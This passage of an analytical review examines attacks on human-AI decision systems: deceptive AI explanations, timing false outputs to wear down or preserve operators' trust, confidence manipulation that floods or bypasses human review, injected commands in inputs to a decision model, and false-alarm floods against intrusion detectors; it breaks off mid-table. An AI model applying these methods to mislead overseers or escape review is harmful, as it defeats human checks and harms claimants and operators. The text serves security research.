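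| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

The two framings with the highest average gaps, 0.91 and 0.86, both used citations or statistics in a neutral tone. Fan and colleagues conclude that the most effective explanations imitate an expert. That is plausible, but the ranking seems unreliable because each combination received only about 45 wrong-answer ratings on average. Combinations with equations probably received far fewer, since equations appeared only in mathematics and logic questions. These combinations fill half of the top ten places and all of the bottom ten, and small samples tend to produce such extremes by chance.

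Fan and colleagues' conclusions about which users are most vulnerable also need careful reading. They name people with less formal education, younger people and people who already trust AI. The gap was smaller for participants with only a high-school education (−0.26) than for those with a master's degree (−0.59), but both groups trusted wrong answers about equally (4.37 and 4.38) and differed in how much they trusted right ones. Participants aged 18 to 24 had a smaller gap (−0.14) than those aged 55 to 64 (−0.57), but the older group trusted wrong answers more (4.75 compared with 4.49).

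The conclusion about prior trust in AI is based on how much people trusted wrong answers, not on the gap between their trust in wrong and right answers. People who strongly trusted AI beforehand rated their trust in wrong answers fairly high, at 4.61, but they rated their trust in right answers at 5.78. Their gap of −1.17 was the widest of any group, though the group had only about five people. The level of trust in wrong answers would matter to an attacker who just wants those answers accepted, and education made almost no difference to that level.

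### Whether the framing did the harm

Near-equal trust in right and wrong answers could mean that persuasive framing made the wrong ones believable, or that participants didn't know the answers and had no other information to judge by.

Lack of knowledge would explain much of the pattern. On easy questions, trust in wrong answers fell sharply even though the explanations used the same kinds of framing. When participants said they had relied on their own knowledge, they rated wrong answers 4.47 and right ones 5.76 on average. The near-equal averages of 4.53 and 4.59 exclude those ratings, and therefore many of the cases in which people could tell right answers from wrong ones. On hard questions, the wrong answers may have appealed to participants before they read any explanation, because exam writers choose wrong options that look right to someone who doesn't know the subject.

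The experiment can't separate the two possibilities. The right answers came with explanations built from the same templates, so the two conditions differ in whether the answer was correct, not in how persuasive the framing was. To measure the harm done by framing, one would need

harm = average trust in a wrong answer with persuasive framing − average trust in the same wrong answer with a plain explanation

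Every dimension had a plain version, so some wrong answers could have had an entirely plain explanation, but Fan and colleagues don't report these as a control group. Their closest comparison is between reasoning styles. In health and the physical sciences, elaborate reasoning earned about as much trust as a plain rationale. Wrong answers earned the most trust on health questions, so elaborate reasoning probably wasn't the cause there, though citations or tone might have been. Participants rated their trust but made no decisions of their own, so the results can't be used to estimate a.

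*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) does compare false outputs with and without an explanation. In its experiment, 1,192 participants judged information such as news headlines with an AI system's help, giving 23,840 observations. A deceptive classification swayed their beliefs more when it came with a deceptive explanation than when it appeared alone. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, perhaps because someone inventing a reason can choose whatever sounds best. This is better evidence that an explanation can itself do harm, although the experiment again measured beliefs rather than decisions made at work.

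## How attacks exploit trust over a series of decisions

Operators usually make many decisions with the same tool, and they follow it less after noticing its mistakes. In the acceptance formula, each mistake they notice lowers a, the chance that they accept the next false output, so the attacker loses some influence. But suspicious operators also reject more of the tool's correct outputs, which in the benefits office would do more harm than the attack.

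This feedback only works if the operator finds out about the error. An analyst who closes an alert because of a false "scheduled backup" summary, and never learns of the theft, has no reason to trust the tool less.

Depending on the goal, an attacker may want the feedback to preserve or weaken people's trust in the tool. A fraudster who plans to submit false claims all year wants the staff to keep trusting it, so the false outputs should be few and hard to notice. An intruder might instead want the security team to lose trust in its tool, so that the analysts ignore a true alert on the night of the theft. Obvious errors help this intruder even if nobody acts on them.

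### Errors on easy tasks

In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who wants to destroy people's trust in a model. Earlier research had suggested that people judge a model by whether it agrees with them when they feel sure of the answer. If so, a model should lose more trust by misnaming a familiar bird than an obscure one.

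Lu and colleagues first asked 179 people to identify birds in photographs without help, and used the share who gave the most common answer as a stand-in for people's confidence. They then trained a model to predict from a photograph whether confidence would be high or low, and it was right 87% of the time.

In the main experiment, 225 valid participants each sorted 26 photographs into nine kinds of bird. For each photograph, they gave a first answer, saw the answer of an image model that was normally 96% accurate, and then gave a final answer. Lu and colleagues attacked 5 of the first 16 photographs with small changes that made the model name the wrong bird. Some participants saw attacks on five random photographs, and others on the five where people were most likely to feel confident. The false answer was either a random bird or the one that looked least like the bird in the photograph.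 Combining these two choices made four groups.

The last ten photographs were the same for everyone. They were moderately difficult, and the model named every one correctly. Lu and colleagues used them to measure reliance in two ways:

- The reliance fraction is the share of all tasks on which the participant's final answer matches the model's.
- The switch fraction covers only the tasks on which the participant's first answer differed from the model's. It is the share of those on which the final answer matches the model's.

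Suppose a participant initially agrees with the model on four of the ten photographs and switches to its answer on three of the other six. The reliance fraction is 7/10 and the switch fraction is 3/6. Because the model was right on all ten, the reliance fraction is also the participant's accuracy, so a lower reliance fraction means more wrong decisions.

Attacks on high-confidence photographs reduced the reliance fraction more than attacks on random ones (p = 0.031). The difference in self-reported trust was marginally significant (p = 0.07), and the difference in the switch fraction was not significant. Which false answer the model gave made no clear difference. Even for the reliance fraction, the timing of the attacks explained only about 2% of the variation between participants.

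The mixed result leaves some doubt about what changed. A second participant might at first agree with the model on only two of ten photographs, then switch on four of the other eight. This participant is as willing to switch as the first but has a lower reliance fraction (6/10) because their first answers were worse. But the switch fraction uses fewer tasks per person, so it is noisier and could miss a real difference.

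All four groups saw attacks, so the experiment only compares attack timings. Measuring how much either timing reduced reliance would require a group that saw no attacks.

A larger experiment with ordinary errors didn't find the same pattern. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

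Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants bid 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, not a significant difference (p = 0.161). The number of failures also affected bids less than it would have if participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate and had cared only about the average payoff. They would then have bid about 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five.

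This doesn't directly contradict Lu's result. Anthis's participants watched the tool fail at a task they weren't doing themselves, while Lu's participants had just named a bird with some confidence when the model disagreed. An error may reduce reliance more when it contradicts an answer the operator has already given.

### Choosing the next attack

Lu and colleagues also designed a strategy for an attacker who decides task by task whether to attack. It uses a hidden Markov model, in which each person is in one of a few trust states that nobody can observe directly. On each new task, the person may move to another state, with a probability that depends on the current state, whether people tend to feel confident about the task, and whether the attacker attacks. The new state, people's usual confidence about the task, and the presence or absence of an attack then determine how likely the person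 is to accept the machine-learning model's answer.

The attacker sees only whether the person accepts or rejects each answer, and uses this to update the estimated probability of each trust state. Before every task, the attacker compares the expected results of attacking and not attacking, looking ahead two tasks at most. The aim is to maximise

U = w_a N_accept + w_r N_reject − c N_attack

N_accept and N_reject are the numbers of answers the person accepts and rejects, and w_a and w_r are how much each accepted or rejected answer is worth to the attacker. N_attack is the number of attacks, and c is the downside of each attack for the attacker, such as the risk of getting caught.

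In their tests, Lu and colleagues set w_a to 0 and w_r to 0.5. If an attacker made six attacks, each lowering its utility by 0.2, and the person rejected 12 answers in 20 tasks, the attacker's utility would be 0.5 × 12 − 0.2 × 6 = 4.8. If the person would have rejected five answers without any attacks, the attacker's utility would have been 2.5 anyway, so the attacks would have added 2.3.

This utility counts rejections rather than wrong decisions, so the attacker still gets 0.5 when a person spots a false answer and decides correctly. That makes sense for an attacker whose only goal is to make people stop using the tool, but a high utility doesn't show that people's decisions got worse.

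Lu and colleagues tested the strategy only on simulated people. They compared it with never attacking, attacking half the tasks at random, attacking every high-confidence task and attacking every task. When attacks required few resources, the strategy did about as well as attacking every task. When they required a great deal, it did about as well as never attacking. It did better than all four when attacks required a moderate amount.

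The first set of simulated people followed a hidden Markov model fitted to the real participants' decisions on the first 16 photographs. This favoured the strategy, because the attacker used the same kind of model to predict their decisions, and real people may not fit that model as well.

A second test mixed two invented types of people. Sceptics rejected most answers under all conditions. On high-confidence tasks, the other type accepted 90% of unattacked answers but only 20% of attacked ones. On low-confidence tasks, they accepted 80% of unattacked answers and 60% of attacked ones. For this type, an attack was worth 0.35 on a high-confidence task and 0.10 on a low-confidence one, before subtracting costs.

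The strategy won again, but in this test each person's acceptance depended only on the current task, so no attack could affect later decisions. The attacker gained by choosing which tasks and people to attack, not by wearing down trust.

### Early and late attacks

An attacker who wants to keep the decision maker's trust has a different timing problem. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) analysed it in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, the position paper that also contains the all-or-nothing rule, with its reliance score and threshold.

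In their model, the reliance score R changes after each task according to how well the tool seemed to do. If d is the operator's evaluation of the tool on task i, from 0 to 1, the simplest version of the rule is

R_(i+1) = αR_i + (1 − α)d_i

The weight α sets how much past reliance counts relative to the latest task, so reliance changes slowly when α is high. The full model also includes the operator's self-confidence and the task's risk, complexity and urgency, but Fan and colleagues left these out when they analysed timing.

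Suppose reliance starts at 0.8, the operator follows the tool only while reliance is at least 0.7, and an attack reduces the operator's evaluation to 0.3. With α at 0.2, reliance drops to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, and the operator stops following the tool. With α at 0.8, it drops only to 0.70, so the operator keeps following it. Fan and colleagues assumed a low α in their analysis but used 0.8 in their simulations, so the analysis and simulations describe different operators.

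They measure the damage with an attack score, the average loss over all n tasks:

AS = (1/n) Σ L(y_i, y′_i)

L measures how far the final decision y′ is from the correct one, y. If a wrong decision counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the attack score is the expected share of wrong decisions. This score includes errors that would have happened without an attack, so it is meaningful only when compared with the score for the same tasks in the clean condition.

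Let e_M be the model's normal error rate, e_H the operator's error rate when deciding alone, and e_A the loss when the operator follows an attacked output. Fan and colleagues assume that the operator trusts the tool at first and that one attack is enough to end that trust. An attack on the first task makes the operator decide the other n − 1 tasks alone. An attack on the last task leaves the operator following the tool throughout. The scores are:

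- first task: AS = (e_A + (n − 1)e_H) / n
- last task: AS = (e_A + (n − 1)e_M) / n

The table applies their formulas to ten tasks, with a model error rate of 0.2 and an attack loss of 1. In the final row, the operator decides tasks 2 to 4 alone and then follows the tool again.

| Tasks attacked | Attack score, human error 0.1 | Attack score, human error 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| First | 0.19 | 0.37 |
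| Last | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| First two | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Last two | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| First and last | 0.33 | 0.39 |

If operators err on 10% of tasks on their own but 20% when they follow the tool, an attack on the first of ten tasks slightly improves their decisions overall. They get that task wrong, but then stop following the tool and use their own better judgement on the other nine. Over 100 tasks, the same attack would reduce their error rate from 20% to about 11%. The attacker would do better to wait until the last task, because the operators would follow the less accurate tool until then.

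This reverses if operators err 30% of the time on their own. An attack on the first task then raises the expected number of errors from 2 to 3.7. The false output accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the other 0.9 comes from the operator refusing to follow good advice on the nine tasks the attacker left alone.

A second attack can be useless or even counterproductive. If the attacker targets the first two tasks, the operator has stopped following the tool by the second, so the score is the same as for a single attack. When operators are more accurate than the tool, attacking the last two of ten tasks does less damage than attacking only the last, because operators who see a false output on the ninth task learn not to accept the tenth.

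The apparent benefit of an early attack depends on the operator never trusting the tool again. Fan and colleagues assume this for a single attack on the first task, but for attacks on the first and last tasks they assume trust recovers in between. If trust also recovered from the fifth task onward after a single early attack, the score at a human error rate of 0.1 would be 0.25 instead of 0.19, and the attack would do harm.

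A low α doesn't justify the assumption either, because it makes trust recover as quickly as it falls. In the example with α at 0.2, one good evaluation of 0.9 would raise reliance from 0.40 back to 0.80. Trust stays low in their analysis because they assume a distrustful operator always judges the tool to have failed. An operator who compared the tool's outputs with the correct answers would see that it was right 80% of the time.

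Fan and colleagues simulated every number of attacks from zero to ten on a sequence of ten tasks, with error rates of 0.2 for the model and 0.1 for the human. Two attacks produced the highest attack score, and adding more either left it unchanged or lowered it. The two attacks did the most damage when one came at the start and the other at the end, and the least when they were consecutive. Scores were also higher when the model or the human was less accurate, and human accuracy had the stronger effect. They were higher, too, when operators needed less reliance on the tool to follow it.

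No people took part in these simulations. Spacing out the attacks helps in them because the model assumes that trust recovers between attacks, and the best number of attacks depends on how quickly it recovers. An office would need data from real operators on whether trust recovers, and how quickly, before it could use the model to make predictions.

### Attacks on teams

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested planned attacks on 25 teams of three university students, who played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the players first answered a question individually. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the options, and each divided influence points among the three players and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. Everyone then saw the correct answer, so they could tell who had been wrong.

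In the first ten rounds, there was no attack and the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the other 15, a planning algorithm decided whether the assistant would give a true or a false answer. Whenever the answer was false, it was the same wrong answer that the team's most accurate player so far had chosen, so the assistant seemed to confirm the opinion of the person the others had most reason to believe.

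The algorithm was designed to do as much damage as possible before the team stopped giving the assistant points. It had to predict how the players would respond to each answer, and Musaffar and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

One was a cognitive model, which treats trust as a random quantity with a Beta distribution:

trust ~ Beta(1 + w_s n_s, 1 + w_f n_f)

Here n_s and n_f count the assistant's successes and failures, and w_s and w_f set how strongly people respond to each. If both weights are 1, average trust after eight successes and two failures is 9/12, or 0.75. One more failure lowers it to 9/13, about 0.69. After only two successes and no failures, average trust is also 0.75, but a failure then lowers it to 0.60. Under this model, a failure lowers trust less when the assistant has a long record, so an attacker gains by behaving well first.

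The other was a small neural network trained on data from the game. It predicted the players' points from who was right in the current round and how accurate everyone had been over the previous five.

Both attacks lowered the teams' average scores compared with their first ten rounds. The drop was statistically significant for the 13 teams that faced the neural network (p < 0.01) but not for the 12 that faced the cognitive model (p = 0.12). Teams facing the neural network also scored significantly less under attack than those facing the cognitive model (p < 0.05). Players gave fewer points to the assistant's answers as the game went on, but not soon enough to prevent the drop in scores.

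The before-and-after comparison has a weakness, because the attack always came second. Players might have become tired, or the later questions might have been harder, and either would also lower the score. Practice could have raised scores and hidden some of the harm. A team that played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant would show how much scores change without an attack.

Figures from Musaffar and colleagues make harder questions an unlikely explanation. The figures cover 375 rounds, equivalent to 15 of the 25 teams. Hard questions made up 47% of the questions in the first ten rounds and 49% in the rest. Average accuracy, weighted by the number of questions at each difficulty level, rose from about 42% to 45%. If the accuracy figures are for the players' own answers, the players weren't getting worse at trivia.

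It is less clear how much the planning contributed. The assistant may simply have been wrong more often during the attack, and the same number of random mistakes would also have lowered the score. The comparison between the two attackers is more informative because both attacked in the same rounds. It suggests that predicting people's trust more accurately makes an attack more harmful, though with groups of 12 and 13 teams, differences in skill could explain some of the gap.

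The neural network also needed data on how accurate everyone had been in recent rounds. Musaffar and colleagues acknowledge that most real work doesn't provide such prompt and clear feedback. A benefits office, for example, may take months to discover a wrongly approved claim. With such a delay, an attacker would find it harder to track the staff's trust, but the staff would also have less reason to become suspicious.

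### How much trust carries over

Planned attacks like these depend on trust lasting from one task to the next. The 2026 explanation study by Fan and colleagues found little sign that it did. Participants' trust ratings depended on whether the current answer was right, but the correctness of the previous answer changed them by only 0.01 points on the seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant.

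If operators behaved this way in the ten-task example, they would accept the false output and follow the tool on the other nine tasks. The attack score would therefore be 0.28 no matter when the attack came.

But the participants had little chance to learn how reliable the AI was. Fan and colleagues describe no feedback after each answer, and the questions switched between subjects. People who don't know that the last answer was wrong can't take that into account when judging the next one. The result therefore applies better to a tool whose errors stay hidden than to a trivia game that reveals every answer.

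Over the whole session, trust fell by only 0.005 points per task (p = 0.007), or about 0.2 points over 40 tasks, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell much more steeply after runs of detected attacks, from an average rating of 4.1 after one detection to nearly 2.0 after ten in a row.

The second result is hard to interpret because an attack counted as detected whenever the participant rated it 1 to 3. People who give low ratings to everything will have the longest runs of detections and will also rate the next answer low, so the pattern could appear even if nobody's trust changed.

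People who get feedback may not always respond to it. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of the 7,200 trials, the participant learned whether the AI had been right and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. The estimate didn't change in 67.3% of trials.

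Participants were more likely to change their estimate of the AI's accuracy when the outcome was further from what they expected. When the estimate did change, it moved about twice as far for a given amount of evidence as it did on average over all trials. Some unchanged estimates may hide small shifts in belief, since people round their answers or don't bother to move a slider by one point. The AI's errors were also ordinary ones, and estimating its accuracy isn't the same as deciding to follow it.

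Even so, the pattern doesn't fit Fan and colleagues' 2025 model, in which reliance changes a little after every task. Lu's model of hidden trust states may fit better, because a person can stay in one state for several tasks and then move abruptly to another. An attacker who assumed that trust changes gradually might see no reaction to several errors and then lose an operator's trust all at once. An error after a long run of correct outputs would be most likely to cause this, because the operator least expects it then.

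## How attacks force needless human review

Many tools decide clear cases automatically and refer only uncertain ones to a person. An attacker who makes clear cases look uncertain forces people to check far more cases, even though the tool's answers stay right.

### The referral rule

A model that sorts cases into classes usually gives each class a probability, and the highest one serves as its confidence κ(x) in case x. A tool with threshold θ then follows this rule:

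refer case x to a person if κ(x) ≤ θ, otherwise decide it automatically

Suppose a benefits office sets θ at 0.8. The tool gives a valid claim a probability of 0.93 for "approve" and 0.07 for "reject", so it approves the claim automatically. An attacker who changes the claim's wording might change these to 0.60 and 0.40. The predicted class is still "approve", so the model's accuracy doesn't change, but 0.60 is below θ, so a member of staff now has to read the claim.

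The daily workload is

hours of review = cases × referral rate × minutes per case / 60

If the office receives 10,000 claims a day, refers 2% and spends 6 minutes on each referral, its staff do 200 reviews in 20 hours. If an attack raises the referral rate to 5%, they do 500 reviews in 50 hours. To do this, the attacker only has to make the tool refer 300 of the 9,800 claims it would otherwise have decided alone.

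If the staff decide all 300 correctly, the harm is 30 hours of distraction. If they get 5% of the referrals wrong, and the tool would have decided all 300 correctly, the attack also causes 15 wrong decisions.

The office would notice an attack this large. If claims are independent, chance alone would rarely move the daily number of referrals more than about 40 from 200. But the total doesn't show which of the 500 referrals are needless, so staff would have to open them to find out.

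### How far an attacker can lower confidence

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, described two opposite attacks on a model's uncertainty estimate U. Both look for a small change δ to the input that minimises

γ · U(x + δ), with the size of δ below a limit ε

With γ = −1, this is an underconfidence attack, which makes the model seem less certain. With γ = 1, it is an overconfidence attack. The paper gives the example of a doctor who uses a tumour-outlining tool's uncertainty to decide which scans need more attention. An underconfidence attack would give the doctor needless extra work. The paper implements and tests only the overconfidence attack.

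An attacker can mount an underconfidence attack without knowing the right answers. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller et al., 2024) gives the example of an attacker with no medical knowledge who raises the model's uncertainty on every patient's data, so that a hospital orders unnecessary tests.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) carried out both attacks on image models in *Calibration Attacks*. Their main method makes a small change to an image and checks the model's output. For the underconfidence attack, it keeps the change only if the top class stays the same and its probability moves closer to the runner-up's. The attacker needs to see the model's probabilities but not its inner workings.

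On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack lowered one model's average confidence from 0.916 to 0.465, while its accuracy stayed at 88.1%. The attack needed an average of 74 queries per image. On German traffic signs, average confidence for the same type of model fell from 0.980 to 0.591. If a system sent every image below 0.8 confidence to a human reviewer, the CIFAR-100 average implies that it would send at least 42% of the attacked images, and probably many more.

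Lowering confidence was also easier than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images with a confidence of about 90%, a drop of ten percentage points took 8.5 queries on average and a rise took 36.5. The attack was harder to detect than an ordinary one. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, one detector's score fell from 90.1 on the ordinary attack to 54.2 on this one, though another's fell only from 99.8 to 90.2.

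An attacker would have a harder time at the benefits office, because applicants don't normally see the tool's confidence and can't submit the same claim 74 times. The attacker could practise on a substitute model, but this weakens the attack. When Obadinma and colleagues built the attack on one type of image model and used it on another, average confidence fell only to 0.78.

### Dual denial of decision

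*DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2022) proposed "dual denial of decision" attacks, which drain both computing resources and human attention. The idea starts from sponge attacks, in which an attacker sends inputs that make a model use as much energy or time as possible. Shumailov and colleagues used one to raise the response time of Microsoft Azure's translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The attacker doesn't have to send more requests than usual, so limiting the number of requests doesn't help.

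Tag and colleagues extended this idea to the people who work with a model. In their main version, called an underconfidence attack, the attacker moves a case into the region where the model has low confidence, so the tool refers it to a person. The attack doesn't have to slow the model. As in a sponge attack, each input looks legitimate but takes far more resources than it should. An organisation can add computers fairly easily, but adding trained reviewers takes longer.

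In one scenario, automated airport gates check passports and faces and send doubtful cases to an officer. The cameras also record what is behind each traveller. An attacker could buy or hijack electronic advertising screens there and show images that disrupt the face check. Officers would then have to check large numbers of ordinary travellers, which could draw security staff away from more sensitive areas.

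In another scenario, a lender runs an emergency loan programme after an environmental disaster. A model handles the clear applications and refers the uncertain ones to experts. The attacker submits applications containing keywords associated with risk, so the model refers more applications. People who urgently need money then have to wait for an expert, and waiting times can grow quickly once the queue is overloaded.

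Tag and colleagues also expected reviewers to make worse decisions. A person who sees that a normally reliable tool is unsure may become less confident too. The researchers cite work in which mental performance declined significantly during tasks lasting 30 to 60 minutes. If fatigue raised the benefits staff's error rate from 5% to 8%, they would make 40 errors on 500 referrals, compared with 10 on the usual 200.

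They propose measuring how much attacks worsen decisions, slow responses, increase demands on attention and increase misclassification. They ran no experiment and list how vulnerable such teams are as a question for future research.

*Too Much of the Same* (2026), a later study with people, gives another reason to expect errors, though it did not examine attacks. It tested tools that learn which cases to pass to a person. Participants were less accurate on whichever class made up most of the cases they received. In exploratory analyses, they seemed more likely to switch to a wrong answer after a long run of identical answers.

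Suppose half of the benefits office's usual 200 referrals are valid claims. If the attacker adds 300 more valid claims, 80% of the referrals would be valid. The study suggests that staff would then reject more valid claims. One might instead expect them to get used to approving claims and miss the few bad ones.

### Sending people the wrong cases

An attack can also change which cases people review without changing how many. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, measured this with two quantities:

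- Coverage is the share of cases that the tool decides automatically.
- Selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

One attack lowers the model's confidence when its answer is right and raises it when the answer is wrong. If a change would alter the predicted class, the attacker halves the change and tries again, so accuracy stays the same.

One of their targets was SelectiveNet, a type of network that learns which cases to hold back. In the version they tested with a VGG16 image model, coverage was 77.8% and accuracy was 93.54%. The attack raised selective risk from 0.67% to 8.29%. For every 10,000 images, this means:

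| | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Decided automatically | 7,780 | 7,780 |
| Wrong among these | 52 | 645 |
| Held back | 2,220 | 2,220 |
| Wrong among these | 594 | about 1 |

People reviewing the images held back would do exactly as much work as before but find almost nothing to correct, because nearly all the errors would now be among the images they never saw.

This was close to the best case for an attacker, who had full access to the model. The comparison also keeps coverage constant, but with a fixed threshold the number of referrals could change as well. Without access to the model, the attack still raised the error rate of EfficientNet, another image model, from 6.9% to 30.1%, averaged over all levels of coverage. Both versions require the attacker to know the right answer for each image or have another model that predicts it well. Galil and El-Yaniv mention the person only as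 an expert the user might consult, so their results don't include the expert's time or mistakes.

It isn't clear how well adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, protects a model's confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv found that it gave no significant protection against their attack. Ledda and colleagues (2024) found that adversarial training narrowed the range over which an attacker could move a model's uncertainty. Both findings could be true, because Galil and El-Yaniv's attack only has to change the order of cases, and small shifts can be enough to do so.

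Some tools choose between several experts. In learning to defer, a component called the rejector gives a score to the model and to each expert, then sends the case to whichever has the highest score. It learns from the loss

Σ c_j · 1[r(x) = j]

where r(x) is the rejector's choice, the bracket equals 1 for that choice and 0 for all others, and c_j is the cost of leaving the case to j. This cost can include both mistakes and the price of an expert's time.

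In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) designed one attack that sends cases to any unsuitable decision maker and another that sends them to a particular expert. A specialist paid per case might work with an attacker to get more cases through the second attack.

On CIFAR-100, the first attack lowered the whole system's accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%. Sending images to a deliberately weak expert lowered it to 13.4%, while sending them to one of the better experts lowered it only to 54.4%. The smaller drop understates the harm because the better expert would still have to do the extra work.

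The experts in this experiment were simulated and had a fixed 94% chance of being right on their assigned categories. They didn't get tired, and the loss counted only mistakes, with no penalty for consulting them. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can misdirect cases, but not how many extra hours a real team would spend or how its accuracy would change.

### Two costs of a confidence threshold

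*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured errors and extra referrals to human reviewers together. It tested typed decision models, which are language models that choose from a fixed set of answers and attach probabilities instead of writing text. The best known is Jev, made by the company TypeSafe. Web services often act on such a model's answer when its confidence is high and send the remaining cases to a person.

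In Hu and colleagues' benchmark, the attacker writes part of the input, such as a support ticket or a note on an insurance claim. The attacker may aim to make the service act on a wrong answer, or to increase its review load by lowering confidence in right answers. Hu and colleagues used 862 questions and 12 kinds of edits, and removed edits they judged to have changed the correct answer.

The threshold test used only questions that a model had answered correctly with a confidence of at least 0.8 before the attack. When these questions were repeated unchanged, 99.4% of Jev's answers stayed above the threshold, and none of those was wrong. The table shows the results for attacked questions, including those for two open models, Kev-4B and Decider-4B.

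| Model and attack | Sent to a person | Automatic and wrong | Automatic and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, all edits | 41.3% | 13.8% | 44.9% |
| Jev, command to return a chosen answer | 57.9% | 41.3% | 0.8% |
| Jev, command attached to a wrong option | 55.2% | 0.8% | 44.0% |
| Kev-4B, all edits | 49.0% | 2.5% | 48.5% |
| Decider-4B, all edits | 21.5% | 33.3% | 45.2% |

Attaching a command to a wrong option seldom made the service act on that option, but it made the service send more than half of the questions to a person. An evaluation that counted only wrong automatic decisions would make this attack look almost harmless. Of the two open models, the same edits mainly created extra work with Kev-4B and mainly caused errors with Decider-4B.

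If claims at the benefits office behaved like these questions, an attacker using the full mix of edits on Jev would need to manipulate about 726 claims to force 300 extra referrals. About 100 of the 726 would end in a wrong automatic decision. If the attacker instead attached the command to a wrong option, 543 claims would be enough, and only about four of them would be wrongly decided automatically.

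Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the errors but increased the work for people, who would have to handle 62.3% of attacked questions. Jev decided the other 37.7% automatically, and 7.9% of those decisions were still wrong.

Hu and colleagues designed their search to produce wrong answers, so the extra referrals were a by-product. An attacker who aimed for low confidence might force more referrals. But in *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), an attempt to fill a review queue with harmless requests worked on some models and not on Jev.

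Nobody reviewed the referred questions in JevAdvBench, so the 41.3% measures how much work reviewers would receive, not how long it would take or how well they would do it.

### Cases that never reach a person

An overconfidence attack keeps a case away from the person who should review it. Suppose the benefits tool favours approving a false claim, but with a confidence of only 0.6. It would normally refer the claim to a member of staff, who might discover the fraud. If the claimant can raise the confidence to 0.9, the tool approves the claim automatically. In the acceptance formula, an operator has some chance of rejecting a false output, but here no operator reviews the claim.

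Ledda and colleagues describe a similar risk for police who monitor crowds with a tool that counts people on video. The tool may undercount in bad light or extreme weather, and officers would know to ignore the count if its uncertainty was high. If an attacker lowers the uncertainty, the officers may trust the count and not realise that a crowd has become dangerous.

In Obadinma and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100, the overconfidence attack raised the model's average confidence from 0.916 to 0.996. With an average that high, at most 2% of the images could have a confidence below 0.8. The model was wrong on 11.9% of all images, so a tool that refers only images below 0.8 to a person would accept wrong answers on at least 9.9% of all images. Some of those errors would have passed the threshold without an attack, because the model was already very confident.

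The attacker may not need to know which answers are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of an attacker who wants to bankrupt a lender and raises the model's confidence whenever it recommends granting a loan. Some of these borrowers would repay, but the lender would also approve risky loans that it would otherwise have checked.

This kind of attack is much harder to notice than a flood of referrals. If ten fraudsters at the benefits office avoid review, the staff have 190 referrals instead of 200 and finish an hour early. A difference of ten is well within normal daily variation.

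## How false alarms and false rankings use up operators' time

A forced referral takes up a person's time because the tool reports low confidence in a case. False alarms can also take up time, even when the tool reports high confidence, because a harmless event can look just like an attack. An attacker can create such events on purpose, or reorder a queue so that operators work on harmless cases while an important one waits.

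### Deliberate false alarms since 2001

Early intrusion-detection systems mostly compared network traffic with signatures, which are patterns typical of known attacks. Anyone who knew what triggered an alert could send harmless traffic that triggered it. Signature matching required no machine learning, but detectors that use machine learning have the same weakness.

Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, called this "squealing", after the pig in the logo of Snort, the open-source system they tested. They could trigger nearly all of Snort's alerts, and they described five uses for this:

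- hiding a real attack among false alarms
- making an innocent machine look like the attacker
- discrediting the system's logs as evidence
- getting staff used to a harmless activity until they dismiss it, then using the same activity in a real attack
- feeding false data to a system that learns what normal traffic looks like

An attacker needs many false alarms at once to hide an attack, but may need only a few to get staff used to an activity. The staff would then filter out alarms about that activity, thinking they were improving the system.

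In March 2001, the FBI warned about Stick, a program that automated floods of false alarms. Tedesco and Aickelin (2008) write in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* that a flood can fill the system's storage, make it lose alerts or stop working, or leave the analyst unable to tell real attacks from false ones. Only the last effect is a distraction, and sometimes the machine failed first. Habu (2001) reported on Snort's mailing list, in *Is Stick not dangerous?*, that Snort crashed about 20 seconds into a test with Stick.

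Attackers can also exploit the way detectors learn from data. At the National Academies workshop, the computer scientist Wenke Lee described an early attack by his team on a model that detected computer worms. Alongside the real attack, the team sent fake traffic that in effect corrupted the model's training data.

### When real attacks are rare

False alarms are a problem even without an attacker, because harmless events vastly outnumber real attacks. If p is the share of events that are attacks, d the share of attacks that raise an alert, and f the share of harmless events that do, then

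P(attack | alert) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this to a small computer installation with about 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. The table assumes the system detects both intrusions.

| Harmless events that raise an alert | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Alerts that are true |
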